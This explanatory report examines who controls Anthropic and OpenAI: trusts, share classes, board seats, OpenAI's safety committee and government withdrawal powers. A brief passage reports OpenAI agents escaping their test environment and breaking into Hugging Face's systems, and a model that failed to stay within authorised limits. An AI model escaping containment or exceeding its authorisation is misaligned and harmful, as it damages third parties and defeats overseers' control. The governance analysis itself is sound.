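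The charter in force shortly before the listing answered part of the objection. In October 2026, loops read it and found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust. Even with the Trust's consent, converting its share into ordinary stock required a supermajority of several share classes. Any means of dismantling the Trust therefore had to be in its unpublished trust agreement. A separate Voting Agreement, also private, might have bound the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The charter thus protected the Trust, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the private agreements weakened that protection.

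Some critics of AI companies' governance still preferred Anthropic's structure to the alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged it better than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

### How the Trust has used its power

As far as is known, the Trust has used its power only to appoint directors. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. His arrival gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board, well before the September 2027 deadline. Still, when the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether the Trust really elects a majority, he gave only a qualified yes.

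The Trust's majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust (Narasimhan, Chris Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings) and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie. Because the Trust left the seat empty, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have decided any evenly split vote for about five months. There is no public sign that the board did split.

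*loops* found in the same charter that the Trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions. For example, Anthropic had to tell the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before a majority of the shares changed hands. The notice gave the Trust time to act through its directors, but no right to block the action itself.

The trustees have changed quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, is also a trustee, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, is the chair. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees, so a trustee who wants to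 stay has to please the other trustees more than the company.

The four trustees are distinguished, but none made their name in AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may suit its power to choose directors, since choosing sensible ones takes judgement about people. The Trust does not have to interpret a model's test results itself, but it does have to recognise when its directors are misreading them.

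The trustees must be financially disinterested, but the directors they choose can hold shares in Anthropic. Financial Express reports that Hastings has 9,410 shares as restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. A donor-advised fund he set up, which is an account for charitable giving, also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Neither sum is likely to sway a billionaire much, and the fund's gains would go to charity.

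### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document US companies file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The company listed on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the offer price as $83 a share.

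Buyers got only one of the company's five classes of common stock. The table combines the descriptions by NDTV Profit and thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and other shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
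| T | The Trust | The election and removal of Class T directors, and generally nothing else | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the company's share structure with those of others, including the New York Times. The newspaper is the closest precedent for the Trust, because one family's special shares elect most of its directors. Technology companies often give founders extra votes, but it is unusual to combine these with an arrangement like the Trust.

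The founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth roughly $280 million at the offer price, without weakening that control. Financial Express reports that the founders also kept most of their Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote. Together, the seven founders therefore have about 61% of the votes on general matters.

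Each of the seven continuing founders has one vote in Founder LLC and the majority decides, so any four can direct the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Protos also notes that Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member of Founder LLC.

### How the seven seats are filled

Accounts of the new board differ on the Trust's share of it. The Tech Portal gives the Trust four of the seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes a more complicated division:

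- The Trust elects three directors directly.
- The other shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes in those elections.
- The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which La Nación expects the founders to control.

The two accounts are compatible if the seventh seat counts as a Class T seat with a condition attached. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports this, since he also says the Trust elects a majority of the board but calls one of its seats "trickier". La Nación's description is therefore probably right, and the Trust can elect a majority only with the committee's cooperation.

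The listing seems to have shifted power towards the founders. Before it, the Trust elected four directors, holders of ordinary shares elected two, and investors with preferred shares elected one. Now the founders' votes can decide all three shareholder seats, so investors have lost the reserved seat they gained in 2023. The Trust now shares its fourth seat.

The Trust's voting power made it possible for a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the Trust's nominee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and its president, on the nominating committee.

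### If the Trust wants to replace a director

If the trustees decide that a director has stopped taking safety seriously, they can remove her if she holds one of the three seats that the Trust fills directly. The five trustees vote their single share as a unit, and no other shareholder votes on the removal. If the trustees decide among themselves by simple majority, three of them are enough to remove her.

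The founders have the final say over the three shareholder seats. Four of them can direct the Class F share, which outvotes all Class A shares combined, and the Trust's share generally carries no vote on these seats. Protos reports that Anthropic warns public investors they cannot change the outcome of such an election "regardless of how they vote".

The Trust's influence over the chief executive is limited for the same reason. The Trust could replace its three directors on the seven-member board with people who wanted to remove Dario Amodei, but they would still need a fourth vote for a majority, from either the seventh director or someone the founders had elected. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

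Replacing directors is also a clumsy way to change one decision. New directors owe the same legal duties as the old ones and may reach the same conclusion once they see the evidence. But a director who knows the Trust can remove her may consider its views without being replaced, and the power probably works this way most of the time.

### If the founders and the Trust disagree over the seventh seat

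If the founders' and the Trust's directors vote as two blocs of three, the seventh director has as much voting power as either bloc. Only the Trust can nominate someone for the seat, and only the committee can approve the nominee. If the two sides disagree, neither has the votes to win, so the outcome depends on who already holds the seat.

If the seat is occupied, the committee can keep the director there by refusing to consent to a removal. The founders get their way if they like the incumbent. If they don't, they cannot install their own replacement, and the Trust gets its way without acting.

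An empty board seat remains unfilled, which mostly favours the founders. The six remaining directors can split three to three, and a tied proposal normally fails. The Trust's directors could then block anything that needed the board's approval, such as a merger, but they could not pass a resolution giving management orders. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on releases, as they did under Anthropic's 2025 policy, they could go ahead with a release while the board was deadlocked.

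The founders' position would be stronger still if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has kept his right to break ties in votes where he has no conflict of interest. He may have lost that right, since loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably be a conflict, but a tie would not remove him anyway.

The Trust could instead try to change who sits on the committee. A board normally chooses its committees' members, so four directors who side with the Trust could replace the founders' allies, unless the charter fixes the committee's membership. But the Trust controls only three votes, and the most obvious source of a fourth is the seventh seat.

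The two sides would probably settle on a director acceptable to both, who could be fair-minded or merely have no strong views. The founders can wait longer, since an empty seat hurts them less.

### If founders and employees want to weaken the Trust

An ordinary shareholder vote probably could not take away the Trust's powers. Under Delaware law, a company's board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. The law also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T, so it could block such an amendment even if the founders backed it with their 50.1%.

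The founders would have a better chance of overruling the Trust if they could use a provision like the one from 2023, which let a supermajority act without the trustees. Mowshowitz claims that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This is plausible because Class E gives employees votes only on special matters and no economic rights, and it expires when the founders' share does. Anthropic probably created such a class because some important decisions needed employees' votes, and these likely include decisions about the Trust's powers.

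The claim remains unconfirmed, though, because it depends on the amendment threshold and on how many votes Class E carries. Suppose the rule required 75% of the votes, counted as they are on general matters. The founders would have 61% and would need another 14 points, more than a third of the votes they did not hold. If the rule counted only Class A shares, the founders would start with about 22% and would need the support of many outside investors as well as their own staff. Class E could close the gap in either case if it carried enough votes.

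The founders probably cannot change the Trust's powers alone, but they may be able to do it with the employees. AI Lab Watch worried early on that investors would overrule the trustees for the sake of profit. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing has shifted the threat from investors to insiders, and public shareholders might not be able to stop them even if they all sided with the Trust.

Employees could be a useful check. Mowshowitz says Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would therefore be those who had given up the most money, and they may care more about the company's mission than its share price. But they would still have some reason to want a higher share price, because it would make their gifts larger. Employees may also trust their founders more than five outsiders they rarely meet.

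### What the structure protects against

Anthropic's main argument for the structure is that it protects the company's mission from investors. Gadinis illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also weigh the public's interests. The founders' share is a second defence, because no bidder can buy a majority of the general vote on the stock market.

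Anthropic says its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

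Anthropic faces business pressure from its spending commitments as well as its shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it can pay the first year's bills. After that, it will need customers to keep buying its models or investors to keep providing money.

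Google and Amazon can influence Anthropic without votes. Each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. However, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, however much it uses. A delayed model would reduce Anthropic's income without reducing those bills, and neither the Trust nor the founders' share protects the company from that financial pressure.

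Anthropic also argues that it needs room to correct mistakes. The Standard reports that, in its filing, the company explains some of the provisions for the distant future as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is a fair concern with a body that chooses its own members. Trustees could misjudge the technology or fall under the influence of a government or a rival, and the company would need some remedy. But the Trust may need to restrain the same people who hold that remedy. A narrower rule could have let a court or an independent panel replace trustees for misconduct, without letting insiders change the Trust's powers because they disliked its decisions.

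Critics object most strongly to how much outsiders must take on trust. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that because public shareholders get no voice in running the company, they must have faith that the founders will do the right thing for humanity. The filing uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warns that Anthropic may not achieve that purpose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly argues that Claude's users can buy shares or pay for a subscription, but a small group will still decide questions of safety and acceptable use.

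Giving public shareholders more votes would not obviously make Anthropic safer. Many would prefer faster growth, and the Trust exists partly to resist them. The stronger criticism is that the Trust has no authority to stop a release. To halt one, it would have to find out about the plan, persuade or replace its three directors, and win a fourth vote, all before the release. A veto over releases above a stated level of capability would be much more direct, but it would require the trustees to judge technical evidence, so the Trust would need staff and probably different trustees.

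Gadinis expects the listing to at least make more information available. Anthropic must now publish its finances regularly, and he thinks investors' questions will lead it to disclose more than the law requires. Trustees and journalists can read the answers too. But public disclosures are unlikely to include test results for an unreleased model, so the Trust will still depend on management and its own directors for the facts it most needs.

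### After the founders

The founders' control will last only until most of them have left, when the Class F share will end and the Class E shares with it. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving three years. This is a staggered board, an old defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer who can replace only a third of the directors each year needs at least two annual elections to gain a majority. Most large American companies have abandoned the practice because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

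Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share passing to someone who does not support its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This safeguard is weak on its own because the new holder could choose directors who read those provisions loosely.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. It would probably be the strongest single force on the board, because there would be no founders' share to outvote the other shareholders and no Class E votes to help overrule the trustees. But he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the founders will still have more power than the Trust when the company makes its most dangerous decisions.

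## Who has the final say at OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has the final legal say. Its board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, which Anthropic's Trust cannot do. But the nonprofit's board had wider legal powers in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back five days later.

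### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company.

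In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Four votes out of six were enough, and the board did not have to consult anyone. It told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

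Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues to run a new AI research team. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

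The board kept its legal power throughout those five days. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. But if they had refused to reinstate him, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

People still disagree about why the staff revolted. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees were protecting their money. A former employee who had signed the letter told Lovely that the lawyers' statement was false. Staff were in the middle of a tender offer, which would have let them sell shares to investors, and "people had millions of dollars on the line". The former employee also said that many signed because they thought the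 company would otherwise die. We can't tell from one anonymous account how common either motive was, but both were reasons to sign regardless of what employees thought of Altman.

The board had formal authority over OpenAI but not real authority. Its position was especially weak because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power, so they would lose little by leaving. The board also never published its evidence, so employees who cared about the mission had no particular reason to take its side. A fuller explanation might have divided the staff, but Microsoft's offer would have remained.

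The board had also chosen its most disruptive power. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened every employee's job and savings. Holding back one model for a month would have threatened much less, and few employees would have resigned over it.

### The bargain with two attorneys general

After the dismissal, investors became wary of nonprofit control. Lovely reports that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, many had declined to invest because of it. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put in $30 billion but could take back $10 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run itself, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

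The attorneys general of California and Delaware could obstruct OpenAI's restructuring. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that lawyers for both states insisted that the public mission survive the restructuring. Delaware hired outside lawyers and financial analysts for the talks, though it rarely has reason to do so over a nonprofit's charter.

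OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a list of commitments, which the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a signed memorandum of understanding:

- **Directors.** The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it does, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
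- **Duty.** On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- **Releases.** The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require precautions up to halting a release.
- **Information.** The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given on AI safety and security.
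- **Separate directors.** Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- **Notice.** The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a material reduction in its Class N rights. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority.

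The duty is stricter than the usual one for a PBC, whose directors balance the public purpose against profit, but it covers only safety and security. It probably wouldn't cover lobbying against a safety law or most decisions about products and prices.

The SSC can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Without this power, the company could weaken the committee by setting lenient thresholds.

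### Who can enforce the terms

The attorneys general have power mainly over the Foundation, because they regulate charities and not ordinary companies. The Foundation has power over the company, so most of the terms depend on the Foundation's directors being willing to act.

| Term | Who can act | How |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | The Foundation's board | It votes its Class N stock |
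| The mission-only duty | The Foundation; possibly other shareholders | They remove the directors or sue them |
| The SSC's power over releases | The SSC and the Foundation | They invoke the contract, or the Foundation replaces the company's directors |
| Notice, separate directors and public reports | The attorneys general | They go to court; for California, the Superior Court in San Francisco |

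Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could do more than enforce the last group of terms. The coalition, which includes lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, thinks the states could intervene if the Foundation kept a company director who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. In either case, it says, the Foundation's directors would be neglecting their duties to the public. This is plausible, but an attorney general would have to learn of the decision and prove what motivated it, and the model would probably be on sale by then.

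The states also cannot veto the changes that require notice. The 21-day notice period gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and decide whether to sue. It does not begin until the Foundation has supplied all the required information, so OpenAI cannot use up the time by sending a vague letter.

Shareholders are unlikely to enforce the mission-only duty, since it requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests. Lovely found that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its public purpose. The memorandum is supposed to protect the public, but members of the public are not parties to it. Both sides can also end it by written consent, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it.

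OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, is even harder to enforce. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another developer and start assisting it if that developer comes close to building AGI first and shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. OpenAI's directors would therefore still decide whether to honor the promise.

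### If the SSC refuses a release

The committee was much weaker when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a body that would make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its four original members, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board adopted a document defining its authority. The 2025 agreement preserves that authority, but the document defining it is not public.

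If the SSC refused to approve a model that the company badly wanted to sell, the company would have to hold it back. It could add safeguards or supply more evidence, and in most cases the committee would probably then agree to a release.

If the SSC still refused, the company could seek support from the Foundation's board, of which the SSC is a committee. The memorandum specifies who may chair the SSC but not who else must be on it. A majority of the Foundation's directors could therefore presumably replace the other members, or reduce the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and if they voted together they could outvote the other two.

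As directors of the Foundation, the nine directors must serve the mission, but as directors of the company they must balance it with shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. The memorandum requires annual training on how to keep the two sets of duties separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

The Foundation's financial interest in the company makes the separation harder. It owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The Trust's special share at Anthropic, by contrast, gives its holder nothing when the company's value rises. The Foundation can answer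 that it will spend its gains on charity, including work on making society more resilient to AI, but that argument could justify almost any profitable release.

Overruling the committee would still be risky. Kolter or another member could resign and explain why, and an attorney general would have an obvious case to investigate. The directors would also struggle to say which part of the mission required them to replace the people objecting to a release. These risks probably protect the SSC more than its place in the organisation does.

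The Safety and Security Committee's power to block a model release is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive, but easier to use. If the committee blocked a release, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, and its staff would keep their jobs and shares. Dismissing the chief executive would be as dangerous as it was in 2023, because employees could still threaten to leave and Microsoft would still have billions of dollars at stake.

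### What the committee has done

The best evidence comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, it had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted.

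This sworn testimony shows that the committee had done more than approve whatever management sent it. The witness did not say how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The company's easy compliance could mean that it respects the SSC or that the SSC had asked for little. No release is publicly known to have been stopped for good.

The Hugging Face incident was a harder test. In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed system where the company was testing them. They broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Its staff had seen warning signs for weeks, but in late June those handling the problem advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

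A veto over releases did not help here, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The SSC's authority also covers how the company develops models, so the committee could probably have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the problems. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. Kolter's right to information might not have helped, since it covers only what the company's board receives. Employees who do not report a warning to the board have no obligation to report it to him.

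OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation into the incident. Kolter had made no public comment by 11 September, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI adds a well-known AI opponent to its board of directors* (Syzov, 2026). California's attorney general has opened his own investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. His investigation could become the first real test of whether the states will enforce the agreement's terms.

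While OpenAI was dealing with the incident, it was preparing to release a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra. Syzov writes that the SSC has the final decision on such releases, so it presumably approved Astra's launch in early September. But it had no complete published standard to judge the model by. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, dates from April 2025 and describes no safeguards for models at the "critical" level of risk. The company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. It had promised two weeks earlier to update the framework but had still not done so. The committee did not need a written standard to block the model, but without one, outsiders cannot tell whether its approval was reasonable.

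OpenAI then dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. It is not publicly known whether the SSC ordered the decision, agreed to it, or only heard about it.

The same uncertainty applies to a pause that month in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models. The company later wrote that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports, and described it as its own decision. Management may have acted on its own judgement, or because it expected the SSC to object. These decisions are much stronger evidence that OpenAI can put safety ahead of a launch than that the SSC made it do so.

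In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that all three end up putting money first when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their legal structure. The events of 2023 fit her argument well, because the staff's shares and Microsoft's investment helped defeat a board with full legal control. A shelved model and a costly pause fit it less well, although a company preparing to sell shares to the public also has commercial reasons to avoid another incident like the one in July.

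### The criticisms, and what OpenAI has answered

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report reviewed the agreement term by term. It listed most terms as met or presumably met, but raised concerns about the Foundation's oversight and about how little OpenAI had made public.

#### Overlapping boards

When the coalition wrote its report, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, the chief executives of two banks that are OpenAI customers, had joined both boards in July. The coalition counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

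OpenAI responded most clearly on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government job, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

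In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the term, which requires two such directors. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair. Read literally, this could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and nobody is known to have done so. But even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets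 the requirement, and California has not publicly said otherwise.

Two directors out of 11 have little voting power on the full board, but Christiano may have more influence on the SSC. In September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four are still members, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority.

#### Staff

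Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants, but its first full-time employees arrived only in March 2026, and it still had no chief executive. The SSC's part-time members are supposed to check a company with thousands of employees.

At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI nonprofit and the company, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company does the research and "ensures safety". A committee that relies entirely on the company's researchers will find it hard to notice what they have missed or played down, even though the company may well be the right place for safety research.

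The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement about what that means. The SSC could ask for its own team of testers under this provision at any time. The Foundation's board would have to support the request, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company that would have to provide the resources.

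#### The scope of "safety and security"

The mission-only duty and the SSC's approval right both apply to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what the phrase covers. It surely covers a model that might help someone build a weapon. Other cases are less obvious. Not For Private Gain, for example, asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Under a narrow reading, the company could make such decisions on ordinary commercial grounds without asking the committee. The contract between the company and the Foundation presumably has more detail, so publishing it would settle much of the argument.

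The attorneys general have not published a definition either. Their public statements have been about enforcement in general. When the restructuring closed, California's Rob Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye" on OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

#### The missing report

The agreement also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The coalition wanted the report to include when the SSC had used its powers, what it had known before the Hugging Face incident, and how many people work for it. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could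 leave out those details and comply with a long account of its charitable grants.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the July appointments as part of the preparations for this. OpenAI has not said what will happen to the Foundation's powers when it goes public, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation will keep them.

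The memorandum does not end those powers when the company lists. The Foundation keeps control over appointments as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the company needs its written approval to create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. However, the Foundation could choose to give up its Class N stock. Investors might press it to do so before they buy, and the decision would again belong to the Foundation's board, where nine of the 11 members are also directors of the company. The attorneys general would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the stock would be a change of control.

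A listing could also weaken the Foundation's control more gradually. By Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation's own shares make such a vote difficult to win. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation owns 26%, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favour removal. If new share sales reduced its stake to 15%, that figure would fall to 78%.

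Microsoft's position is stronger than it looks from these percentages. It held about 27% after the restructuring, so the other shareholders could not have removed a director against the Foundation's wishes without Microsoft's help. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so removal is more useful for intimidating directors than for taking over the board.

The SSC's approval right comes from a contract, not from shares, so selling stock to the public would not dilute it. The company and the Foundation could agree to change the contract before a listing, but they would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI would probably have to describe the arrangement in its registration document, because investors would want to know who can stop the company from selling its next model.

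## Which governments can stop a frontier AI model, and on what grounds?

A government can take an AI model off the market without the consent of the developer's board, its founders or any trust. The United States did this to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and China requires approval before most public AI services can launch. The European Union can also withdraw models but had not publicly done so by early December 2026. California's and New York's frontier-model laws provide for reports and fines but do not let either state stop a release.

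Governments have four main legal powers over a model: they can demand information, fine the developer, require changes such as extra safeguards, or keep the model off the market.

A fine leaves the model on sale, and it deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

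### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

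The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, through a department called the AI Office. Its powers build on each other:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can require documents and answers from a developer.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and even its source code.
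3. **Changes (Article 93).** It can ask the developer to comply with the law. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can also ask for measures that reduce the risk.
4. **Removal (Article 93).** It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

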